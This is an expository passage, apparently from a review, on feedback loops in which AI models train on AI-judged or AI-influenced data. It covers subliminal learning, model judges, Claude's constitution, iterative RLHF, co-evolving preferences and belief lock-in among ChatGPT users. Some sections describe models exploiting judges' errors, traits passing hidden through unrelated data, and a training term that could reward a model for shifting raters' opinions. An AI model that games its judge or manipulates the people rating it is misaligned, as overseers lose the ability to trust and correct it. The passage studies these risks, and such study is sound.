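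In another version of the experiment, Guo and colleagues had a larger model score the passages on tasks such as answering questions about them, and kept the best 70 percent. The consistent structure then lasted, which it did not when they kept a random 70 percent. Selecting outputs by an outside standard can therefore change the result of repeated training, and when people choose which outputs to keep, their preferences may supply that standard.

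Which values survive depends largely on where the prior comes from. *Model 16*, a tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, notes that a prior can be innate or acquired from culture. A language model's closest equivalent to a prior comes partly from its design and partly from its pretraining text. If a developer repeatedly fine-tunes the same pretrained model on its own output, the theorem suggests that later generations will drift back toward that model's tendencies. Values the developer taught only at the start would fade, along with any corrections it stopped repeating. If people wrote most of the pretraining text, the surviving values would still depend on human judgment, but only on judgments made before the chain began.

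A developer that pretrains each generation of models on a new web crawl also changes the prior, because the crawl includes earlier models' output. The theorem assumes a fixed prior, so it doesn't establish where such a chain ends.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

A value can also pass from one model to another through text that doesn't express it. In experiments from 2025 on subliminal learning, which Xie and Hu describe, researchers fine-tuned or prompted a reference model to prefer owls. They had this teacher model generate data unrelated to owls, then trained a fresh copy of the reference model on it. The copy came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered the data for proper formatting. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. A developer therefore can't reliably keep out a value by removing every text that mentions it.

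The effect did not appear when the teacher and student started from different reference models. The data therefore seem to carry the preference in patterns specific to one model's parameters, so transmission would be more likely between models built from the same base than between unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues' finding that political and religious leanings passed through grade-school mathematics does not fit this explanation well, because their students were smaller than their teachers and presumably started from different parameters. Nobody has explained the difference, so using a different base model may not reliably prevent transmission.

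Xie and Hu point out that subliminal learning also differs from model collapse, because the inherited trait can be harmless and need not reduce quality. The experiments cover only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a trait would grow or fade over several steps. Xie and Hu list whether such traits would persist that long as an open question.

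## Language models as judges of other models

A developer can shorten the loop by having a language model judge another model's answers. The judge's biases then reach the next model through its ratings, without first changing people's opinions or the text on the web. Raters who secretly consult a chatbot have a similar effect, but a developer who uses a model as the judge does so deliberately, to save time and money.

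### Training on AI feedback

The procedure is close to approval training with human raters. People write down principles, such as being honest or avoiding harm. A model produces several answers to a prompt, and a judge model picks the one that best fits the principles. The developer uses these choices as it would use human comparisons, and the trained model can then judge answers for its successor. Fortune (2026) describes a related step in which a model uses the principles to critique and revise its own answers during training.

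The formulas for approval training give a rough idea of when a judge's bias would grow. Suppose answers A and B fit the principles equally well, but the judge picks A 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that every new model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and that after training it becomes the next judge and picks A as often as it would write A. If β, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.5, the first trained model gives A 69 percent of the time, the second 84 percent and the third 96 percent. If β is 1, the figure stays at 60 percent. If β is 2, it falls to 55 percent and then to 53. Under these assumptions, the loop is self-reinforcing only when the penalty is weak.

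Enough human comparisons would stop the lean from growing. If people with no preference between A and B make some of the comparisons, each round multiplies a small lean by roughly m / β, where m is the share of comparisons that the model makes. With a β of 0.5, the lean fades only if people make more than half of the comparisons.

In practice, a model acting as a judge can choose an answer it would not have written. A model that tends to flatter people may still mark down flattery when given a principle against it. The principles can therefore add an influence from outside the feedback loop, depending on who wrote them and how faithfully the judge applies them.

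### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has trained its models on written principles since 2023. It began with a list of separate principles. In January 2026 it replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), an 84-page document that explains the reasons behind the principles.

In its announcement of Claude's constitution, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers, all of which can train future versions of Claude. Later Claude models therefore learn from the judgments of earlier ones by design. The announcement gives no figure for how much of the training data comes from Claude. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two main writers, said in a talk at Yale Law School that creating and grading training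 data is a more important use of such documents than giving them to a model as instructions (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). He was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

Earlier models also helped write the document. The title page lists "several Claude models" among the authors. According to the acknowledgements, they commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text for the human authors. Claude models therefore contributed some of the wording of the standard by which later Claude models judge answers. The acknowledgements don't identify the passages, so it is hard to tell whether these contributions affected the values or only the prose.

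People still made most of the choices. Amanda Askell wrote the majority of the text, Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and the outside commenters included philosophers, AI researchers, a priest and a bishop. When the parties whose instructions Claude follows disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. One reason Askell and colleagues give for human oversight is that training may have given current models flawed values without the models being aware of it. This oversight is an outside check as long as the people who make the final decisions don't rely too heavily on Claude's advice.

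Anthropic asks current Claude models for feedback on the constitution and hopes that future models will recognize themselves in it. Agreement from a model trained on the document is weak evidence that the document is right, since training would probably have produced agreement with a somewhat different document too. Disagreement is more informative because it appears in spite of the training. Anthropic writes that it wants to know if Claude disagrees after genuine reflection, and that it plans more formal ways of asking.

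Claude's constitution can influence models that nobody deliberately trains on it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that the constitution and discussion of it will spread through the public text that later models learn from, including other companies' models. Anthropic could revise the constitution but could not cleanly remove the old version from that text. The post also proposes that Anthropic always consult both Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and announce publicly when it overrides either. That would make the process easier to follow, but it would also give the model a more formal role in setting the standard for its successors.

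### Preferences that model judges have and people lack

Even when people write the principles, a model judge can reach verdicts they would not have given themselves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges favor five surface features common in model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the majority preference counted as the human choice. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots then judged the same pairs.

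The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons, and in more than half of those about jargon or vagueness. They came closest to people on list formatting, which people also liked. The chatbots instead favored flattery, choosing the more flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so people slightly disfavored the features that the reward model favored.

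All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of the models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. They suggest that reward models turn such slight imbalances into strong preferences.

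Some of that strengthening comes from how scores work. A reward model that learned the 54.4 percent figure perfectly would give jargon a score advantage of only about 0.18, but if two answers differed in nothing else, the one with jargon would get the higher score every time. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring answer would likewise turn a slight preference among annotators into a uniform choice. But this can't explain the whole difference, because people in the controlled comparisons leaned the other way on average.

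The researchers also tried to correct the reward models. They had GPT-4o add an unwanted feature to answers that annotators had already rejected, then trained the reward models to rank the altered answers below the chosen ones. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon, and their performance on a general test of reward models did not decline. But disagreement rose by about four or five points on list formatting and flattery, because the training overcorrected preferences that had not been too strong. Developers can evidently correct a known bias in a judge, but they need to check each correction against new human judgments.

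Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, give some reason to doubt that judges from different companies would cancel out one another's peculiarities. They took 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents. They then had 18 models from 11 companies rank each document's sentences by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking.

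Readers and models both tend to pick sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths, which produces some overlap by itself. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap expected from position and length alone, then divided the rest by the number of sentences each reader or model picked. In a typical 70-sentence document, each picked 14. Two readers shared 4.1 of these, about 0.6 more than expected, for a score of 0.040. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, shared 8.7, about 2.8 more than expected, for a score of 0.203.

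That pair agreed unusually closely. The median across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, still more than twice the figure for readers, and the smallest models agreed with one another only about as much as readers did. Simple sentence-picking algorithms that predate language models showed no agreement beyond what position and length explain, so following a fixed procedure is not enough to produce the agreement seen among models. Models from 2026 agreed with one another about three times as much as models from 2024 did (0.178 and 0.056), though the newer group also had more of the largest commercial models. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but no model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another.

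The comparison favors the models in two ways. The researchers told the models to look for important sentences but gave the readers no instructions. The models also ranked their choices, so the researchers could take the top ones, but when a reader had highlighted too many sentences, the researchers had to pick from them at random. When they treated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 the same way as the readers, the pair's score fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved the gap between the models and the readers.

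Choosing important sentences is also a different task from judging answers, and even more different from judging values. But the result fits Schroeder and colleagues' comparison of Llama's and GPT-4's labels, and suggests that a second model is a weaker check than a second person. The models' shared preferences may also be hard to correct. Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared the sentences that only models chose with those that only readers chose on 11 surface features, such as the use of definitions. After controlling for position and length and adjusting for the number of features tested, they found no statistically significant differences. Bharadwaj and colleagues could write counterexamples against jargon because they knew to look for it, but nobody has yet described what the models in the highlighting study have in common.

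### Retraining the judge on the model's own answers

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training continues, because the model it scores starts to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Developers therefore often retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current model's answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can fail because the model's answers influence what the retrained reward model learns.

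When a language model judges another model's answers, each score can be treated as the sum of the answer's true value and an error. Training on these scores rewards a high score whether it comes from the value or the error. The trained model therefore drifts toward answers that the judge overrates, especially kinds of answers the judge has rarely seen. Retraining the judge on the new answers may correct the mistake, but by then the model has moved toward other overrated answers. Researchers call this failure alignment collapse.

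Their abstract describes feedback that reinforces the errors the model exploits, while their informal explanation describes a model that moves on to new errors as earlier ones are corrected. Only the first process is self-reinforcing. In the second, people who watched only for the original error might think that retraining had worked.

To find out what standard training leaves out, the researchers worked out how a model would change if training took account of its effect on the future judge. Such a model would in effect maximize

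effective reward = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the current judge's score for answer y to prompt x, and is the only term standard training uses. I(x, y) is the change in the judge's parameters that would result from giving the answer slightly more weight in retraining, and ḡ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the judge's average score for the model's answers. The product of I(x, y) and ḡ is positive if retraining on the answer would raise that average score and negative if it would lower it.

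The proposed correction adds an approximation of the missing term, based on how retraining on an answer would change that answer's score. If the judge overrates an answer, accurate feedback will lower its score later, so the correction lowers it now. If the judge underrates an answer, the correction raises its score. Suppose answer A scores 8 but is truly worth 5, while answer B scores 7 but is worth 8. Standard training favors A. Correcting half of each error changes the scores to 6.5 and 7.5, so training favors B.

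The full term also favors any answer that would make the future judge rate the model more highly, whether or not the higher rating is deserved. In Gauthier and colleagues' setup, accurate feedback limits this problem. But if the feedback came from people whose opinions the model could change, the term could reward the model for changing those opinions.

#### The toy example

In the simplest test, an answer is a list of 50 numbers, and only the first three matter to people. The ideal answer has a 2 in each of those three places and zeros elsewhere, and its true value is 10. An answer whose first three numbers are at a distance of 1 from the ideal has a true value of 7.4, and one at a distance of 3 has a true value of 0.7. The judge scores answers by a weighted sum of all 50 numbers. It starts with weights near 1 on the three that matter and small random weights on the other 47. In each of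 300 rounds, the model changes its answer slightly to raise its score, and the judge adjusts its weights after seeing the answer's true value.

A weighted sum can't represent a peak, because if the weight on a number is positive, a larger number always scores higher, even beyond the ideal. Under standard training, the model increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise its score, and the true value of its answer dropped. With the correction, the model ended close to the ideal. However, the correction's formula includes the true value, so the corrected model had direct information about the target, while the standard model could get such information only through the judge. The example shows how the failure can happen, but its setup favors the correction.

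A second simulation used small neural networks as judges. Standard training again failed with the smallest judge, but a larger one largely prevented the collapse. Training the small judge on all past answers, instead of only the most recent 50, also largely prevented it. Similarly, adding new data to the old prevented the worst declines in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments. A developer may therefore avoid the problem with these ordinary measures instead of the correction. The paper acknowledges that collapse is most likely when the judge is too simple to represent what people value. For moral values, it is hard to know how large the judge must be.

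#### The test with Llama

The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for 500 rounds. In each round it wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one that scored highest. The judge was a separate small model that learned from comparisons as training went on. The researchers tested two forms of the correction. One used the "true" preferences directly. The other estimated the judge's error from how its scores had changed at its last update, on the reasoning that a score that had just fallen was probably too high. The second form is the practical one because developers don't know the true value of an answer.

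After training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the resulting models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction using estimated errors, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction using true preferences, against correction using estimated errors | 446 | 232 | 139 |

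The practical form did only slightly better than standard training. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also trained each version with a single random seed, so another run might come out differently.

A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B stood in for the human raters in this test, and it gave higher ratings to answers it was more likely to generate. The "true" preference was therefore for text that the original model might have written. A correction that pulls training toward this preference may have helped mainly by keeping the model close to the original Llama, which may have been more truthful by Qwen's standard. The published results compare only the three trained versions, so they don't show whether standard training made the original model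 worse. The test does show that the correction can run on a real language model without lowering its scores on general benchmarks.

#### What the argument assumes

The mathematics assumes that the judge has a single best setting for any set of training data and nearly reaches it before the model changes again. The researchers checked the first assumption in their neural-network simulation, and it failed at all 81 points they examined. Their approximation of the correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact calculation.

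The assumption that matters most for values is that each answer has a fixed true value, which accurate feedback reveals. Retraining can then eventually expose the judge's errors, because there is a fixed standard to correct them against. If people's preferences drift as they see more of a model's answers, that standard changes too. If the feedback comes from an earlier model, as it did in the Llama test, the standard stays fixed only while the developer keeps using the same judge, and it may never have matched what people want.

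Preference training also assumes that raters choose between answers according to a particular formula, such as Bradley-Terry. When people choose differently, researchers usually look for a better formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) instead taught human raters to conform to the preference model that an algorithm assumes. This should help the algorithm learn what people want if the teaching changes only how they report their preferences. If it also changes what they want, the ratings will fit the formula better but carry less independent information about human values. Researchers can't tell from a good fit alone which has happened.

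## A mathematical model in which preferences and outputs change together

In their analysis of retrained judges, Gauthier and colleagues assume that the true value of each answer stays fixed. In October 2026, a group at Ohio State University dropped that assumption and modeled people who come to prefer what a model shows them. The group built on earlier work in which preferences stay fixed.

### Fixed preferences

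The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and a user who likes one can ask for a larger version. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects only the enlarged pictures. A developer who trains on it therefore learns from users' choices without hiring raters. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes where such training leads if it continues for many rounds.

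In each round, the model produces K candidates and a person picks one. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. The chance of picking x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K candidates. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model learns to produce outputs in the proportions in which people picked them. When K is very large, this gives

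new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old outputs)

Picking favorites for t rounds has the same effect as approval training with a β of 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1, which is a very weak penalty. This holds even though nobody builds a reward model or gives the new model data on which outputs people passed over.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r keeps rising until people like all the remaining outputs equally. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs people like most among those the first model could produce.

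The process can also favor kinds of output that nobody chose to favor. In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, they favored the generated images that a classifier recognized most confidently. They didn't select for any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became increasingly unequal over the rounds. When the researchers trained on two parts real photographs to one part selected images, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

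The proof that outputs stay near the real data covers only small amounts of selected data. When people choose among four pictures, the selected pictures must make up less than a quarter of the training set for the proof to apply. Real data may also fail to protect against people who choose in bad faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments in which some selections were designed to mislead the model, and a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage.

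### Preferences that drift

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps this selection process but lets the preferences change. It describes each output x by its features φ(x), a list of numbers that might stand for tone, topic or style. A second list, w, describes what people currently prefer. The reward of x is w · φ(x), found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

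Two rules then apply in every round. The first updates the model and the second updates people's preferences:

p_next(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x)

w_next = (1 − δ) × w + δ × m_next

The symbols have these meanings:

- p(x) is the share of the model's outputs that are x, and p_next(x) is its share after retraining.
- p_ref(x) is the share of x in the reference data, a fixed body of data such as real photographs or human writing.
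- η is the fraction of the training data that people selected from the model's outputs. The rest is reference data.
- H(x) is the factor by which people's choices raise or lower the share of x. With many candidates per choice, it equals e^(τ × w · φ(x)) divided by the average of that quantity over the model's outputs.
- τ is the sharpness of choice. The higher it is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer.
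- m_next is the average of the features of the retrained model's outputs.
- δ is the drift rate, the fraction of the distance toward that average that preferences move in each round.

Every feature vector has length 1, and w has length at most 1. Setting δ to zero gives Ferbach and colleagues' case of fixed preferences.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with features (1, 0) and B with features (0, 1), so the reward for A depends only on the first number in w and the reward for B only on the second. At the start, the model gives each answer half the time and people slightly prefer A, with w = (0.55, 0.45). Let the sharpness be 1 and the drift rate 0.1, with many candidates per choice and no reference data.

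In the first round, selection weights A by e^0.55, or 1.733, and B by e^0.45, or 1.568. A's new share is 1.733 / (1.733 + 1.568), or 52.5 percent. The preference for A falls slightly, to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.525, or about 0.547, because the outputs are more evenly split than the preferences. By the second round, A's share is higher than the preference for A, and from then on each increases the other.

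| Round | A's share | Preference for A | A's share if preferences stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.550 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.547 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 0.548 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 57.2% | 0.550 | 57.4% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.561 | 62.2% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 0.629 | 73.1% |
| 15 | 95.5% | 0.742 | 81.8% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.843 | 88.1% |

If the starting preferences are instead 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, the results for A and B swap, and B reaches 99.7 percent. The loop is self-reinforcing, so a difference of 0.1 in the starting preferences determines which answer dominates.

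The last column shows that A would also win with fixed preferences, but more slowly. Drift makes a bigger difference when the first model and the people disagree. Suppose people again prefer A by 0.55 to 0.45, but the first model gives A only 20 percent of the time. With fixed preferences, A's share passes one half after 14 rounds and keeps rising. With drifting preferences, A's share rises to 22 percent by the second round, but by then people have seen so much of B that they slightly prefer it, and A's share falls to 5 percent by the tenth. People would sincerely endorse this result, although they would have rejected it at the start.

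### The same example with reference data

If 90 percent of the training data in each round is reference data that contains A and B equally, η is 0.1. People's choices in the first round again favor A by 52.5 to 47.5, but A's new share is only 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 52.5, or 50.25 percent, and it never rises noticeably above that. The preference for A falls to 0.530 after five rounds and 0.507 after twenty. With the starting preferences swapped, B gains and loses the same small lead, so both runs approach an even split.

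Much of this stability follows from these proportions, which keep A's share between 45 and 55 percent whatever people choose. The drift rule then pulls the preferences into the same range.

The even split also comes entirely from the reference data. If A makes up only 20 percent of those data, it ends up as about 19 percent of the outputs, and people's preference for A also settles at 0.19. Their starting preference of 0.55 does not affect the result. Likewise, if the reference texts mostly defend a moral mistake, people will come to agree with it.

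Wei and colleagues treat the choice of reference data as a way to steer the outcome. They devised a method to find the cheapest reference data that keep chosen kinds of output above a minimum share. In one test with CIFAR-10, they set a minimum of 8 percent each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The method made each of these about 24 percent of the reference data, added a few automobiles and left out the other five classes. All four protected classes were above 8 percent after 20 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the same method to filter out specific content, and they call for developers to be open about which attributes they preserve.

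### What the theorems guarantee

Wei and colleagues proved two main results about these rules. The first concerns training without reference data. Every possible answer is then an end point, meaning that if the model gives only that answer and people's preferences match it exactly, neither the outputs nor the preferences change any more. The researchers also proved that an answer will take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the outputs and the preferences, which they call "winner lock-in".

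The proof requires a very large lead. In the two-answer example, it applies only if A starts with more than 87.5 percent of the outputs and a preference of at least 0.82. The run in the table does not meet both conditions until round 19, when A already has 99.5 percent of the outputs. The researchers claim more broadly in their introduction that even a slightly preferred item eventually dominates. The run in which A started at 20 percent is a counterexample, because people slightly preferred A at first but B won.

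The takeover result also requires that no other answer have exactly the same features as the winner. If people reacted only to tone, two equally polite answers with opposite moral conclusions would have the same features. Selection would favor them equally, so neither would drive out the other.

The second result concerns training with reference data. There is exactly one end point, and every run approaches it, if

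η × (L_p + 2 × L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ). These two numbers limit how strongly the selected outputs can respond to a change in the model's outputs (L_p) or in people's preferences (L_w). At a sharpness of 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so η must be below 1/357. Selected outputs could then make up only about 0.3 percent of the training data.

That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the example shows how far it can be relaxed. Suppose A has a small lead over an even split and people's preferences have adjusted to it. At a sharpness of 1, selection makes the lead 1.5 times as large. Mixing in balanced reference data then multiplies the lead by η, the share of selected answers in the data. In this example, if η is less than two-thirds, the lead shrinks and the even split is the only end point. If η is 80 percent, there are again two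 stable end points, though less extreme ones, and whichever answer had the early lead settles at about 81 percent.

The theorem therefore establishes that enough reference data will prevent lock-in, but it gives a developer almost no guidance on how much is enough.

### Tests with image and text generators

The researchers also ran the loop with real generators, starting with one trained on CIFAR-10. In each round it produced 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained briefly on the selection. They set the sharpness to 5 and the drift rate to 0.01. When the simulated user initially preferred only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred only cats, cats became the dominant class instead. When 90 percent of the training data consisted of real photographs, spread evenly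 over the classes, the shares stayed close to equal in both cases.

A small language model behaved similarly. The researchers simulated a preference for sports and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on short news texts it had written. After ten rounds, more than 90 percent of its texts were about sports.

These runs show that real generators can lock in, but they hardly test the new part of the theory. The simulated users began with an extreme preference, so Ferbach and colleagues' analysis with fixed preferences already predicts the outcome. At a drift rate of 0.01, users also still had about 82 percent of their original preference after all 20 rounds. Raising the drift rate to 0.3 slowed lock-in, because preferences first moved toward the varied images the generator was still producing. None of the reported runs tested whether a slight initial preference would grow.

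The runs with reference data don't confirm the second theorem either. At a sharpness of 5, the theorem applies only if fewer than one training image in ten billion is a selected one, but in the most stable runs one in ten was. The class shares stayed close to equal largely because 90 percent of the data was spread evenly over the ten classes, which kept each class between 9 and 19 percent.

The generators also responded much more weakly than the equations predict. With a sharpness of 1 and a full preference for airplanes, the predicted share of airplanes rises from 10 percent to over 90 percent in about five rounds. In the experiment, the classes stayed close to balanced. The researchers attribute this to choices being nearly random at this sharpness, but in the equations even a mild tendency adds up over the rounds. Brief training and a limited pool of images probably weakened the effect.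 The table for the two-answer example therefore probably overstates how quickly a real system would change.

### How realistic the drifting preferences are

The "preferences" in these experiments were lists of numbers that a computer updated by the drift rule, and no people took part. Experiments with people show that conversations with models can change moral judgments, but some of those changes faded within minutes or weeks. In the equations, preferences return to where they started only if the model's outputs move them back.

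The rule also leaves out influences on people's preferences other than the model, such as friends, old books and the consequences of their choices. Suppose preferences instead drift toward a mixture of the model's outputs and an independent source that always favors A by 0.55 to 0.45. Without reference data, B can then lock in only if the model supplies more than about 9 percent of the mixture. If the source favors A by 0.75 to 0.25, the model has to supply more than a third. People who keep encountering firm reasons for a view outside the model are therefore much harder to lead away from it.

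The mathematical model also represents the whole population with a single list of preferences. Wei and colleagues suggest giving different groups their own preferences and drift rates, but leave open whether the groups would converge. A group that rarely used the trained model might preserve a view that everyone else had dropped, if its choices still reached the training data.

### Several models learning from one another

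With one model and fixed preferences, more selection by people brings the outputs closer to what those people like. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (May 2026) show that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. They also keep preferences fixed, but each model has its own users.

The researchers proved that the pair of models settles at a single end point if both use enough real data. The more synthetic data a model uses, the further that end point can be from the result of training on real data alone. The proofs rely on conditions that they admit are hard to verify for large neural networks.

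To test the effect of selection, the researchers trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with simulated users who liked warm colors and the other with simulated users who liked cool ones. Half of each generator's training data was real and half was selected images. The researchers then gave the warm-color generator 2,000 additional selected images per round. When no more than 30 percent of its generated training images came from the other generator, the additional images made its output warmer, as its users wanted. When the share was larger, they made its output less warm, because adding selected images also added more images that reflected the opposite taste.

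The researchers also argue that selection can backfire even when people's choices push a model in the right direction. Their example uses a text model and an image model, each consisting of two numbers. People's choices push the text model's first number up, as its users want, but that number is lower than before at the point where the two models balance. However, the example's numbers violate the paper's own condition for convergence, so repeated training would move the models away from the balance point. The color experiment is therefore better evidence that selection can backfire.

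The color preferences and the amount of mixing were both extreme, and the researchers describe their experiments as stress tests. They suggest news organizations as a realistic case. If outlets with opposite politics use AI to draft and edit articles, and later models learn from all of those articles, each outlet's editorial choices would also shape the models that the others use.

A developer who tests a model only on its own task might miss most of such an influence. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarize long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, and gave each model only the other's kind of training data. Each model's score on its own task barely changed over the rounds, while its score on the other model's texts improved.

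## The study of converging ideas among ChatGPT users

Wei and colleagues tested their equations for drifting preferences on simulated people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a complete feedback loop among real users. They propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and make people more confident in them, then learn the strengthened beliefs. Eventually a population would settle on beliefs that contrary evidence no longer changes, a state they call lock-in. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of about a year of ChatGPT conversations.

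### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a new school policy is failing, and the developer trains the next version on that conversation and many others. When the same person later asks about the policy, the new version agrees that it is failing. A person who takes this as a second opinion becomes more confident, although nobody has learned anything new. If the developer then trains on the more confident statement, the original impression is counted again.

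Qiu and colleagues describe this process with N participants: one language model and the rest people. All of them estimate the same unknown number, and in each round every participant takes a new measurement with some random error. A participant's private belief is the average of their own measurements, while their combined belief also includes information from others. People receive information only from the language model, which receives it from all of them.

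If confidence means the number of measurements that would justify a belief, the rules for each round are

person's new confidence = own measurements so far + λ2 × language model's confidence

language model's new confidence = own measurements so far + λ1 × sum of the people's confidence

Here λ2 is people's trust in the language model, and λ1 is the weight the language model gives each person. A value of 1 means counting the other's confidence in full, and 0.2 means counting a fifth of it. The new estimate is the average of the sources, weighted by these amounts.

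Adding confidence this way is correct only when the sources are independent. Here, the language model's confidence already includes each person's earlier measurements, and nobody subtracts them.

### The threshold for runaway confidence

Suppose the language model's confidence rises by 1. Each person's confidence then rises by λ2, and the N − 1 people together raise the language model's confidence by another (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this product is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and the total stays limited. If it is above 1, each trip adds more. The threshold is therefore

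(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

With 100 people and one language model, N is 101, so confidence grows without limit if λ1 × λ2 is more than 0.01. If the two values are equal, each only has to exceed 0.1. The table compares values of 0.05, where each trip passes on a quarter of the added confidence, with values of 0.2, where each trip multiplies it by four.

| Round | Measurements taken by everyone | One person's confidence if λ1 = λ2 = 0.05 | One person's confidence if λ1 = λ2 = 0.2 |
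|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 505 | 6 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 13 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 2,020 | 27 | 1,048,567 |

At 0.2, each person is more confident by round 10 than all the group's measurements combined could justify. New measurements then barely change the estimate, which stays close to what the earliest ones indicated.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the participants' beliefs converge on the true value with probability one at or below the threshold and probability zero above it. The theorem is about combined beliefs, although the paper states it with the symbol for private beliefs. A private belief averages independent measurements, so it approaches the true value whatever the other participants do. The group settled on a false value in all 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1, but approached the true value with the product at 0.9.

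"False" here only means not exactly right. In the example with values of 0.2, the final estimate is typically off by less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. Someone working alone would need well over 100 measurements to do as well. The greater danger is an error most people share at the start, because the group would give later evidence against it almost no weight.

The researchers call their condition for lock-in relatively weak, but it depends heavily on how λ1 changes with the number of users. They note that people tend to discount each opinion more when it comes from a larger group. If the language model averages its 100 users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ1 is 1/100 and lock-in requires a λ2 above 1, which means people must give the language model's evidence more weight than their own. The equations also leave out fact-checking and anything a language model learns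 from sources other than people. The researchers acknowledge that both could pull a group away from lock-in.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar loop and finds that it can also help. In the model, each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly averages what acquaintances believe with what an AI system reports. The system's report is an average of its previous report and people's current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, but the shared belief can give some people's evidence more weight than it deserves.

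Acemoglu and colleagues found that a developer who doesn't know exactly how people influence one another can still choose training data that improves learning, as long as the system updates slowly. If it updates too quickly, it learns mostly from beliefs it has just influenced, and no choice of data reliably helps. Separate systems for particular communities or topics improved learning in every setting they considered. A feedback loop therefore doesn't have to make a group's beliefs worse, and retraining less often may reduce the risk.

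### Simulated users and a trusted authority

Qiu and colleagues next tested whether beliefs would converge when participants exchanged sentences instead of numbers. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. One was whether population decline is good for future generations, and another was whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

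In each round, the authority saw a simulated person's belief and beliefs from the rest of the group, then replied with a belief of its own. The simulated person then stated an updated belief in fewer than ten words. A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated every statement on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

The simulated people's beliefs became less varied on all four topics, and each group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two camps with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9. Beliefs converged similarly in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

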